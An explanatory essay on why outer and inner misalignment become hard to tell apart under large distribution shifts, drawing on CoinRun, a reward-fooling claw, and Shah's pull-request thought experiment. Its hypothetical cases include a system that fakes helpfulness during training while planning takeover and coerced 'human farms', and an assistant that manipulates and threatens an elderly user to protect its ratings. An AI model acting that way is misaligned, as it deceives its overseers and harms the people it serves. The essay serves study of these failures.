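# Why the line between outer and inner misalignment blurs under large distribution shifts

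## What are outer and inner misalignment, and how is a failure sorted between them?

An AI system is misaligned when it has acquired goals that conflict with what its developers intended. AI alignment researchers usually trace such failures to one of two sources. In outer misalignment, the developers rewarded the wrong behaviour during training. In inner misalignment, they rewarded the right behaviour, but the system learned a different goal anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, calls these goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Its example of goal misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

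The two terms are easiest to explain for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Developers train a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions and is usually a neural network. In a video game, the observations are the pixels on the screen and the actions are button presses. A reward function scores the behaviour. It can be a few lines of code that award points, or it can rely on an evaluator, which is a person, group or model whose judgement determines the score. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

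The policy is trained in a training environment, the set of situations in which it receives rewards. The situations it encounters afterwards make up the test environment, and any difference between the two sets is a distribution shift. The shift can be slight (new levels of the same game) or very large (a simulator during training, the real world afterwards). In the simplest case, training has stopped by then, so the policy's parameters are fixed and it receives no more reward.

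### Four outcomes

Many alignment researchers have in mind the method of sorting failures that Richard Ngo (2022) set out in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. Ngo considers how a policy that earns high reward in training behaves in a different environment without retraining, and distinguishes four outcomes.

| Behaviour in the test environment | Score under the original reward | Name |
|---|---|---|
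| Incompetent | Not needed | Capability generalisation failure |
| Competent and desirable | Not needed | Aligned behaviour |
| Competent and undesirable | High | Outer misalignment, or reward misspecification |
| Competent and undesirable | Low | Inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralisation |

The reward matters only in the bottom two rows. Someone watching the policy could tell that it was capable and doing harm, but would need to know the reward to tell which of the two failures had occurred.

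The last row includes the word "undesirable" because a policy might score badly under a flawed reward by doing something people liked better, and Ngo thought it strange to call such a policy misaligned. He puts reward tampering in its own category. In these cases, a policy gets high reward by interfering with the process that computes or delivers it. An untampered version of the same reward function might give a very low score, so the failure could be sorted differently depending on which score is used.

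"Competent" is harder to define. A commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that it cannot mean "high-reward", because the fourth row contains competent behaviour with low reward, and that it cannot mean "desirable" either. Another commenter suggested that behaviour is competent if it would score well under some *reasonable* reward function. The word "reasonable" is needed because every policy is optimal under some reward function. Even random flailing is optimal under a function that gives a point for making exactly those movements.

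*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment that fits the third row. Human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so the supervisors rewarded it. The bad behaviour scored highly during training, without any distribution shift, which is often how outer misalignment is discovered.

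### CoinRun

The standard example of the fourth row comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well policies perform on levels not seen in training. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. Collecting the coin earns a fixed reward, and nothing else earns any. A level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

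Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to separate a policy's capabilities from its goal. They trained a policy for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always in its usual place, then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The policy still dodged enemies and cleared gaps, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level unless it happened to run into the coin on the way. The team presented this, along with similar results in mazes, as the first explicit demonstration of such failures in deep reinforcement learning. The version published in 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues), adopted the term "goal misgeneralisation", which Rohin Shah of DeepMind had proposed. The team's slides for that version also include a CoinRun case for the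 first row of the table, in which the policy's skill at the game collapses when the contrast of its input image changes.

A bare count of coins collected is misleading, because anything that runs right will bump into plenty of them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the trained policy on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The policy got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple script that kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. They thought the small gap plausibly came from the policy's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, they found the policy jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Their paper promotes their company's own remedy, so they had an interest in the ordinary policy doing badly. But Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*,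 had already concluded that the policy was not heading for the coin, using a different training algorithm and a neater control. They made the coin invisible, so that the policy could not be heading for it, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes barely changed.

It is less clear what the policy was heading for. Langosco's team trained it with a method that also produces a "critic", a second output that estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So perhaps the learned goal was the end wall. To check, the team made the wall permeable. The policy ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The policy's behaviour fitted "move right" and the critic's output fitted "be at the wall",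 but neither fitted "get the coin". *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a CoinRun policy's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Whichever wrong goal best describes the failure, it belongs in the fourth row, because the behaviour was competent, nobody wanted it, and it earned little of the original reward.

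In the example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so it may seem unreasonable to expect the policy to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level. Koch and colleagues grant this, but reply that the problem is hard precisely because the training rewards did not identify the goal. They add that such proxies are likely to be common in richer environments.

Researchers moved the coin in CoinRun to produce a failure, but they have also found one by accident. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), by Shah's group at DeepMind, describes a policy that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the team replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the policy followed the new bot and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its own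 running score.

### The definitions

Koch and colleagues write the reward as a function $R$ that gives a number to each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. Suppose that a policy trained on $R$ enters a changed environment and gets low reward there, and that it does so because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other objective $R' \neq R$. Then its goal has misgeneralised. Armstrong and colleagues spell the same idea out for a set of training environments $\mathcal{E}$ and a set of test environments $\mathcal{E}'$. Writing $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi^{R}$ for a policy that maximises $R$, they require some $R'$ such that

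$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

The policy behaves like an $R'$-maximiser everywhere, which in training happens to look the same as maximising $R$. In CoinRun, $R$ rewards getting the coin and $R'$ rewards reaching the right-hand end of the level.

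The phrase "appears to optimise" needs a definition, or the random flailer from earlier would count as having a goal. The 2021 version borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it will do. Nothing inside the network has to correspond to the goal. The 2022 version turned this into a calculation. For an observed sequence of states and actions $\tau$, Langosco and colleagues compute $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, the probability of $\tau$ if the policy is pursuing one of a list of candidate goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, its probability if the policy is a device that looks up an action for each observation. They tested this on paths they had generated in a small grid world. A path that led efficiently to the goal's former location was classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999.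 For a path that imitated a memorised route, and wandered at random when started anywhere else, the probability was 0.0674.

The calculation separates incompetence from competent pursuit of the wrong goal. But a path that led to the *correct* goal also scored 0.9999, so $R$ is still needed to tell good goals from bad ones. The team also concede that outside toy settings it is hard to choose a useful list of goals and their weights, and that the computation soon becomes intractable.

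Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would cover any learning system, including language models that nobody has trained by reinforcement. Theirs starts from a scoring function $s$, which rates how well a system does on a set of data. Two versions of a system can both score well on the training data and behave differently on the test data. Which one emerges depends on chance and on the learner's inductive biases, meaning whatever makes it generalise one way and not another apart from the data and rewards. A goal has misgeneralised if three things hold in the test setting:

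- the system is capable of the intended goal, the one given by $s$;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A system is "capable" of a task here if it needs little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. It is "consistent" with the task if it does it well with no tuning. Shah and colleagues call the definition of capability provisional.

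Their simplest illustration is an assistant that learns to book flights by watching a customer, Alice. It scores each flight by weighting three features: cost, number of stops, and whether it flies at night. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In the two training examples, she picks the non-stop flight, which happens to leave at night. The assistant finds weights of 1, −5 and 2, which predict both choices but favor expensive night flights. When given a new list, it books the flight Alice would like least.

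The first condition is the main change from the earlier definition. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure if a policy could not collect a moved coin even after some tuning. Trinh's finding suggests that the classic example fits this definition slightly less well, since a policy with no internal trace of the coin might need more than light tuning to start chasing it.

### Three objectives and one shared step

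Shah and colleagues describe the same distinction in terms of three objectives, following earlier work at DeepMind by Pedro Ortega and others. The ideal objective ("wishes") is what the designers have in mind. The design objective ("blueprint") is what they actually use to build the system, here the scoring function $s$. The revealed objective ("behaviour") is the one that best describes what the system does. A gap between wishes and blueprint is outer misalignment, and a gap between blueprint and behaviour is inner misalignment. The claw was a case of outer misalignment, because the supervisors wanted it to grasp but rewarded it for looking as if it did. CoinRun was a case of inner misalignment, because the blueprint rewarded getting coins but the agent ran to the right.

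Each vocabulary requires the same step. To say that a policy earns low reward in the new environment, that its behaviour departs from the goal given by $s$, or that its behaviour no longer matches the blueprint, someone has to apply the training reward to behaviour in an environment that training did not cover. Ngo states this requirement explicitly.

In CoinRun, carrying the original reward over to the new levels takes no judgement. The reward is a short program that gives a reward and ends the level when the character touches the coin. It doesn't refer to the coin's position, so it runs unchanged on a level with the coin in the middle, and it returns zero for a policy that jumps at the far wall with the coin behind it. The goal that the policy learned has to be inferred, as the permeable wall showed, and it can be hard even to write down a candidate. For a related game about keys and chests,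 *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) falls back on counting the keys that the character is carrying. Ngo expects carrying the reward over to make sense wherever the two environments are fairly similar, as with playing Go against a program and then against a person, or where the reward is fairly general. In a very different environment, he argues, there may be many reasonable ways to do it.

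## Why can the original reward fail to give one answer in a very different environment?

Go is an easy case because its rules determine the winner the same way whether the opponent is a program or a person. *Outer vs inner misalignment* gives rewards based on human evaluations as its example of a general reward, and these can still apply after larger changes in the environment. A program that detects coins works only in its game, but a person can watch a policy play a game, fold a shirt or answer a letter, and score each performance.

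Ngo is more worried about policies that stay competent in environments very unlike their training environment, for instance after moving from a simulator to the real world, or from one task to another. Langosco and colleagues give a reason to worry about these most, which is that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while incompetence can only cause accidents. But the distinction between outer and inner misalignment is least dependable for these failures, because there may be several reasonable ways to apply the original reward in such different environments. If some of them score the policy's behaviour highly and others score it low, the same failure counts as outer misalignment under the former and inner misalignment under the latter.

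Ngo adds that this can happen "even for human evaluators", although human evaluation was his example of a reward that generalises well. A person can score almost anything, but the score can still be ambiguous. It depends on who gives it and how much they know about what the policy did, and people who know the same facts may still disagree.

### Which failures have a definite label?

Ngo makes the argument in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Let $x$ stand for a piece of behaviour together with the situation it occurs in, and let $D$ be the set of all such $x$ that training covered. The original reward gives a score $R(x)$ to everything in $D$. An extension of the reward is a function $\tilde{R}$ that also scores new situations, and that matches the original on the old ones:

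$$\tilde{R}(x) = R(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

Now take a failure in which the policy's behaviour is competent and undesirable. Let $J(\tilde{R})$ be the average score that an extension gives to what the policy did in the test environment, let $c$ be the lowest average that counts as high, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of reasonable extensions. The failure is

- outer misalignment if $J(\tilde{R}) \geq c$ for every $\tilde{R}$ in $\mathcal{F}$;
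- inner misalignment if $J(\tilde{R}) < c$ for every $\tilde{R}$ in $\mathcal{F}$;
- without a definite label if some extensions in $\mathcal{F}$ give a high average and others a low one.

Whether a failure can be labeled outer or inner misalignment depends on which extensions of $R$ count as reasonable. If $\mathcal{F}$ contained every possible extension, no failure in a new situation would ever have a label, because some function would always match $R$ throughout training and then give a high reward to whatever the policy did next. Even CoinRun has a rival extension, which gives 10 points for reaching the right-hand end of the level. Most people would reject it because the reward program refers only to the coin. With only the coin reward left in $\mathcal{F}$, the failure is inner misalignment.

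A large shift blurs the distinction only if at least two reasonable extensions of the original reward disagree about the behaviour in question. Large shifts make such disagreement more likely because they introduce more situations that nobody considered.

Developers can shrink $\mathcal{F}$ by training on situations where the rival extensions give different rewards. When Langosco's team put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the policy became much better at pursuing it on the changed levels. In those training levels, reaching the end and getting the coin earn different rewards, so "reach the end" is no longer an extension of the original reward.

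A policy can still go wrong when the training reward distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy. In a maze game, researchers trained policies to find cheese placed within a region in the top right-hand corner. When the region was larger than a single square, heading for the corner no longer always led to the cheese, and the training rewards reflected this. The policies still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large. These failures are clearly inner misalignment, because the reward distinguished the cheese from the corner and the policies partly ignored the difference.

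### Ten thousand useless pull requests

Rohin Shah devised a case in which two reasonable extensions of the original reward disagree completely. An AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers tell the system what they need and merge the requests they judge useful, and the system earns a reward for each merge. During training, the programmers never misjudge a request. Once in use, however, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging requests that add useless print statements, which only display text.

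Suppose training included 1,000 requests, and the programmers merged exactly the 700 that were useful. The original reward could be one point for each request that a competent programmer would find useful, or one point for each request that a human merges.

| Requests | Points for usefulness | Points for merges |
|---|---|---|
| 700 useful requests that programmers merged in training | 700 | 700 |
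| 300 useless requests that programmers rejected in training | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 useless requests that captives merged afterwards | 0 | 10,000 |

A reward for usefulness and a reward for merges give the same scores on all 1,000 training requests. If the original reward was for usefulness, the system's average fell from 0.7 points per request to zero in the new environment, so the failure is inner misalignment. If it was for merges, the average rose from 0.7 to 1, so the failure is outer misalignment. Both are fair descriptions of what the developers set up, because they wanted programmers to judge how useful each request was and they tied the reward to the merge button.

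Another million training requests of the same sort would not help, because the two rewards would match on those too. The developers would need a request on which the rewards differ, such as a useless one that a programmer merged in exchange for a bribe. They would then have to decide what score it deserved, which they had not needed to do during training so far.

A third possibility is that the developers think the proper score is whatever a free programmer would give after learning how the request came about. In the original story, this reward agrees with the usefulness reward, since a free programmer would reject useless print statements. But suppose the captives merged 10,000 *useful* requests. The usefulness and merge rewards would both give 10,000 points, while a free programmer who had seen the farm would presumably give none.

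Shah says the problem is that nobody knows what rewards the developers "would have" given in situations that never came up in training. Someone has to choose a counterfactual, a specific account of who would have been judging and under what conditions. That choice determines only whether the failure is labeled outer or inner misalignment, since the farms are a catastrophe on every account.

### Why did researchers give inconsistent answers?

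Shah asked a group of more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify this story as outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous. He also gave them a scheming version, in which the system noticed during training that it was being trained. It wrote useful requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful, and was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

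A majority classed the plain version as outer misalignment, but almost everyone classed the scheming version as inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent because the scheming version is the plain version with more information. Someone who thinks the extra detail makes the failure clearly inner should have called the plain version inner or ambiguous.

Shah suggests several explanations. One is that people respond to whichever part of the system the story describes. The plain version describes the training process and its result, which suggests "outer", while the scheming version describes the system's reasoning, which suggests "inner". This explanation predicts the group's answers. But it would be a poor way to sort failures, because most involve both a training process that produced a misaligned system and reasoning by that system that led to harm. Another possibility is that people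 use "inner" to mean that the system deceived someone on purpose. That fits the answers less well, because the plain version doesn't specify whether the system was deceiving anyone, so people would have answered "ambiguous".

The researchers may also have been more consistent than they looked. Perhaps they assumed the plain version included every relevant fact, which would mean the system had not schemed. Shah would bet against this, because descriptions of AI failures routinely leave out the system's internal reasoning. Or perhaps they thought scheming was unlikely and rounded "probably outer" to "outer". Shah doubts this too, but one reader of his account said they had reasoned roughly this way.

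This was an informal quiz with a small group, and the researchers changed their minds quickly once they discussed it. Shah is much less confident that they would be confused if they had time to think. Still, the standard test doesn't support their near-unanimous answer to the scheming version. The rewards in the table above don't depend on the system's motives. Whether it schemed or not, its 10,000 requests earn nothing under the usefulness reward and 10,000 points under the merge reward. Researchers who were sure that the scheming version was inner misalignment must have relied on something other than the score.

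*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* describes a case that one person can feel drawn to call both outer and inner misalignment. Developers reward an AI system for correct answers to questions and penalise it for incorrect ones. The system kidnaps people and forces them to ask it lots of easy questions. The reward seems to be at fault, because a penalty for kidnapping would have prevented this. But rewarding correct answers also seems right for a system whose job is to answer questions, which would put the fault in how the system generalised.

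The essay traces the confusion to the narrowness of the task. For a system meant to do everything, a reward that left out kidnapping would obviously be incomplete. For a question-answerer, people feel that they shouldn't have to mention it. The proposed solution is to decide which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. This produces definite labels by agreement, since it amounts to choosing one extension from $\mathcal{F}$. Two teams that divided the responsibilities differently could label the same kidnapping differently without either being wrong.

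### Where the ambiguity comes from

In some new situations, the reward lacks the inputs it needs. Suppose a simulated robot earns reward according to the distance between its gripper and a block, which the reward function reads from the simulator's memory. A real kitchen has no such memory, so to apply the reward there, someone has to decide how to measure the distance and which objects on the counter count as blocks.

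Human evaluators can also lack the information they need to give a score. If an AI system proposed to fill a large part of the universe with computers running a certain program, whether that was good might depend on whether the program was conscious. People do not understand consciousness well enough to tell, so an honest evaluator might be unable to score the proposal. A commenter on the essay about kidnapping acknowledges that a reward process can be "totally inapplicable to the novel circumstances", but sets the issue aside.

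The original reward can also fail to give one answer when a measurement stops tracking what it measured. In the pull-request case, the merge button measured code quality well as long as free and competent programmers were pressing it. Several links connected good code to reward: the code was useful, the programmer believed it was useful, the programmer pressed the button, and a computer recorded the reward. Any of these links could describe what the developers rewarded. A system that fooled the programmers would score well on belief and badly on usefulness. One that broke into the computer could record rewards without anyone pressing the button, which is reward tampering.

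The original reward can also be ambiguous when two features always occurred together in training, even if neither was a measurement of the other. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then placed it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, where it had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. In 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, the policy went for the gem 89% of the time. Its success rate is therefore 89% if the reward is extended to favour yellow things, but at most 11% if it is extended to favour diagonal lines.

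The team describes the result as goal misgeneralisation *if* the policy was meant to collect lines and not gems. If the developers had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same 102 trials would show it working as intended. The shift was tiny by Ngo's standards, with the same game and walls and two unfamiliar objects. It was enough to make the goal ambiguous because it separated the only two features that identified it.

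A failed measurement can be seen as a special case of this, since the links between useful code and recorded reward also occurred together throughout training and only stopped doing so afterwards. It is still worth treating separately because developers usually know which link they care about, which is useful code rather than button presses. With the yellow line, however, they may have had no preference between colour and shape until the new maze required one.

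### Two kinds of unidentifiability, and "grue"

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation with a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The problem is that the behaviour is often consistent with more than one reward function. They follow Amin and Singh, who in 2016 divided the reasons for this into two classes.

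*Representational unidentifiability* arises because some changes to a reward function don't change how policies rank. For example, doubling every reward doubles the gaps between policies but keeps their order. This doesn't affect how failures are sorted. A doubled reward doesn't match the original scores in training, so it isn't an extension as defined above. If developers had used the doubled reward from the start, they would also have doubled the threshold $c$ for a high score, and every label would have stayed the same.

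*Experimental unidentifiability*, the serious kind, arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would require different behaviour in another situation. A different experiment could distinguish them, but nobody has run it. Langosco's team points out that goal misgeneralisation can arise this way when a policy first encounters the distinguishing situations after training, as in CoinRun.

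The same gap in the evidence can let the policy learn merging when the developers had usefulness in mind, and can leave a researcher who looks back at the training rewards unable to tell which of the two the developers rewarded. In CoinRun the gap affected only the policy, since the researchers could read the program.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before some future time $t$ and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after $t$. Any finite set of observations fits conflicting generalizations like these,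 and any finite set of training rewards can likewise be extended to new situations in conflicting ways.

"Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date, but which description looks simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Goodman showed this by introducing a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" the odd word, because they would have to define it as "grue if examined before $t$, and bleen otherwise". Goodman's solution was that people should prefer words with a longer record of use in successful predictions, and "green" has a much longer record than "grue".

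That solution rules out silly extensions, such as "useful until the first of March, and useless from then on". It does little for the cases in this section, because "useful" and "merged" are both ordinary descriptions with long records of use, as are "yellow" and "diagonal line".

Another difference makes the problem harder for rewards than for emeralds. After time $t$, someone can look at a new emerald and see its colour, but no comparable observation shows what the original reward was for 10,000 coerced merges. A researcher can run the reward code, question the programmers or read the design documents, but treating any one of these as the answer already involves choosing an extension.

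### Is the reward function just code?

Some researchers would say that running the code is obviously the right choice. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a reward function is an explicit part of a program, and that there is little room for controversy about what it is. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, gets +1 for checkmate, −1 for being checkmated and 0 for a draw. Policies for Atari video games often get the score that the game displays. If the reward comes from a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, developers can run it on a new situation, and if it comes from people, developers can ask them. On this view, the original reward always returns a single number, which is enough to classify a failure as outer or inner misalignment.

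Byrnes also sees ambiguity in training, but he locates it in what the system might learn from its rewards. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he lists "reward ambiguity" among the challenges to achieving *inner* alignment. Ngo's argument holds only if the reward itself is ambiguous too.

The objection is right about many cases, including CoinRun and Go. Code that runs unchanged in the new environment determines one extension of the reward, and if everyone agrees that the code expresses what the designers specified, then $\mathcal{F}$ has one member.

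One reply is that in other cases the number may not express what the designers specified. AlphaZero's reward function takes a chess position as its input. It returns nothing useful for a photograph of a kitchen unless someone writes a second program to convert kitchens into chess positions, and then that program determines the score. A reward model, by contrast, returns a number for any input in the right format, including random noise. It is a trained network, and Langosco and colleagues note that a deep network can learn many different patterns that explain its training data equally well. Two reward models could therefore agree on every training situation but disagree about a new one just because they had different random starting weights. If developers used a reward model's output to classify a failure as outer or inner misalignment, the answer could depend on which of the two models they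 had kept.

Defenders of the objection could accept this and insist that the original reward is whatever the code computes, regardless of what anyone intended. This position is consistent, and it makes the pull-request failure outer misalignment, because the code counts merges. But it also makes the scheming version outer misalignment, and almost none of the researchers in Shah's quiz classified it that way. The position also fits poorly with the usual definitions. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward $R$ the "intended objective", which causes no problem in CoinRun, where the code computes what was intended. In the pull-request case, the intended objective was useful code, but the program counted merges.

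A more damaging reply is that a reward the policy never received had no effect on it, because training changes a policy only through the rewards it gives. Suppose CoinRun's programmers had added one line to the reward function: if the coin is anywhere but the right-hand end, give 10 points for reaching that end. The line would never have run in training, because the coin was always at that end. Training would have produced a policy with the same parameters, and it would still have run past the moved coin. But this behaviour would now score highly, so the label would switch from inner to outer misalignment. The label can thus depend on a line of code that had no effect on the policy's behaviour.

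According to this reply, the reward that the code would have given doesn't explain the failure, even where that reward is unambiguous. This assumes that a policy learns about its reward only by receiving it. The assumption is safe for a policy like CoinRun's, which sees only pixels, but a language model that had read the source code of its own reward function might behave differently because of a line that never ran.

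Lauro Langosco, the first author of the CoinRun paper, shares some of these doubts about his team's definition. In an online discussion, he considered an agent that is rewarded for making people happy and ends up locking them in cells and giving them heroin. He classed this as misspecification, because the agent was still doing well on its training objective. That classification depends on counting drugged happiness as happiness, which is one of several ways to extend the reward. He also called the paper's definition flawed in many ways, though he did not know of a less flawed one. He wrote that an agent's goal might concern things the training environment did not represent, and that it is "generally sketchy to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution".

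## Why can't human evaluators settle how the reward extends?

To classify a failure in a new situation as outer or inner misalignment, a researcher could ask what score the human evaluators would have given it. But that question doesn't specify who the evaluators are, what they know, how long they have to think, what condition they are in, or how to combine their scores if they disagree. During training, the developers fixed these details by collecting ratings. For behaviour that nobody rated, someone has to choose the details afterwards, and each choice can change the score.

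### The widow's assistant

Suppose a company trains a voice assistant for elderly people who live alone. Users rate each training conversation from 0 to 10, and the rating is the reward. The conversations are about medicines, recipes and crosswords, and the users' families and the company's staff would have given them the same ratings.

After training ends, the company releases the assistant and stops collecting ratings. The assistant copies a dead man's voice from old recordings and begins using it to speak to his widow. She talks to it for most of the day and stops seeing her friends. The developers are appalled. We count the failure as outer misalignment if the original reward would score the assistant's behavior 6 or more, and as inner misalignment otherwise.

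| What someone has to choose | A choice that gives a high score | A choice that gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The widow | Her daughter |
| What the judge knows | A staff member who hears one tender conversation | The same staff member, after learning that the widow no longer sees her friends |
| How long the judge reflects | The widow, that evening | The widow a year later, when she thinks the voice kept her from grieving |
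| What condition the judge is in | The widow, after the assistant warns her that criticism will drive "him" away | The widow, without that warning |
| How to combine ratings | The median of five staff ratings | The mean of the same five ratings |

For the last row, suppose that five staff members rate the behaviour 9, 9, 8, 2 and 0. The median is 8, which makes the failure outer misalignment, but the mean of the same ratings is 5.6, which makes it inner misalignment.

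Copying the training procedure exactly, by asking the user straight after the conversation, is also a choice about how to extend the reward, much like treating the merge button as the original reward in the pull-request case. It would accept a rating that the assistant got by threatening the user. The developers presumably asked users for ratings because users knew best whether a conversation had helped them, and a frightened user's rating is poor evidence of that. In a footnote to *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo suggests that manipulating human supervisors could count as a type of tampering, which would give the failure a third possible label. He adds that for most purposes it is similar enough to other misbehaviour to leave in the two main categories.

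Some failures get the same label whatever anyone chooses. If the assistant had insulted the widow all evening, almost any evaluator would have given it a low score, and the failure would be inner misalignment.

When the assistant uses the dead husband's voice, the widow and her daughter might disagree about how it has affected the widow's life, what the rating instructions mean, or whether comfort is worth the loss of her friends. More information can often settle a disagreement about facts and sometimes one about what an instruction means, but it may not help settle one about values.

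### What the evaluator believes happened

Evaluators score what they think the system did, which may not be what it did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, express this as a mathematical model. An evaluator cares about a list of features, and gives each feature $i$ a weight $w_i$ that measures how much they like it. Let $f_i(x)$ be how strongly the feature is present in behaviour $x$. The evaluator doesn't see $x$ itself but some observation $o$, such as a video, and forms a belief $b_i(o)$ about how strongly the feature is present. In slightly simplified notation, there are then two scores:

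$$G(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i, \qquad \hat{G}(o) = \sum_i b_i(o)\,w_i.$$

The first is the score that the evaluator's values imply for what really happened. The second is the score that the evaluator gives.

Suppose grasping has a weight of 1 and hovering a weight of 0 in the example of the simulated claw that hovered between the camera and the ball. The claw only hovered, so $G$ was 0. The supervisors believed they were watching a grasp, so $\hat{G}$ was 1. Lang and Forré suggest that developers who knew what the supervisors believed could attribute the 1 in $\hat{G}$ to grasping and reward grasping from then on.

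The same model explains the staff member in the table. Suppose she gives a comforting conversation a weight of 9 and the loss of a user's friends a weight of −7. After hearing one conversation, she gives the assistant 9. Once she learns that the user has lost friends, she gives it 9 − 7 = 2. Her values are the same both times, so a colleague who shared them would agree with her once they both had the facts.

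Lang and Forré point out that an evaluator who sees everything may still be unable to tell whether a feature is present. For example, if a system produces a long mathematical proof, someone who can't follow it gains little from reading every line.

Better observation of the new case also leaves one problem unsolved. Suppose no evaluator in training ever believed that a user had lost touch with friends. The belief $b_i$ for that feature was then always zero, so the training ratings fit a weight of −7 and a weight of 0 equally well. The widow's assistant gets a 2 with a weight of −7 and a 9 with a weight of 0. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, taken over all the observations, cover every combination of features that can occur in the environment. A large distribution shift is likely to break that condition, because it introduces combinations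 that no evaluator had seen or imagined.

Their work is theoretical, and they accept that nobody could write down a real person's full list of features. The model also assumes that the evaluator has a fixed weight for every feature, even those the evaluator has never thought about.

### What the instruction means

Companies often give raters written rules. Suppose the raters judging the widow's assistant must give it a low rating if it deceives the user. The widow knows that her husband is dead and that she is talking to a machine. Two raters could agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether the voice deceives her.

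*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) illustrates this problem with a legal rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart calls the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Logic can't settle the doubtful cases. Someone has to decide whether roller skates are vehicles, a decision "which is not dictated to him", before logic can show what follows.

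Hart also describes how a judge can make this decision without noticing, or while pretending not to. The judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out a few features, such as travelling on land and carrying a person, and treats them as the definition. An evaluator could do the same with training conversations. The good ones were warm and users welcomed them, so the evaluator gives the dead husband's voice the highest score for being warm and welcome.

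Hart suggests that a sound decision in the penumbra seems to depend on some idea of what the law ought to be. This may be good advice for judges, but it would undermine the test for sorting failures into outer and inner misalignment. Evaluators who extended the reward by asking what it ought to reward would give low scores to nearly everything undesirable, so nearly every failure in a new situation would count as inner misalignment, however careless the original reward had been.

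Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, thought that a rule's purpose could settle many such cases. He imagined residents wanting to mount a working Second World War truck in the park as a memorial. Fuller found it intuitively obvious that the rule allows this. If the rule exists to keep visitors safe, a truck on a pedestal doesn't threaten that purpose.

David Turner later made the park rule into an online game that asks players whether various things violate it. In *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, Luu analysed the responses of 36,902 people and found 9,432 different sets of answers. Only 11.7% of people chose the most popular set, although one online commenter described it as crystal clear that those answers were right. The next two sets, chosen by 8.5% and 6.5%, differed only on whether a broken-down wartime tank in a memorial violates the rule, a case close to the one Fuller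 found easy.

These figures make the disagreement look greater than it was on any one question. If 90% of people agreed on each of 20 questions, and their answers to different questions were independent, only about 12% would side with the majority on all 20. Agreement on one question matters more for classifying a single failure, but the whole set matters for deciding whether two evaluators extend a reward in the same way, because an extension has to score every new situation. The players were self-selected visitors to a website, mostly readers of one technology forum. Luu expects them to be more alike than the general population, which would make agreement more likely.

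#### Rules for AI systems

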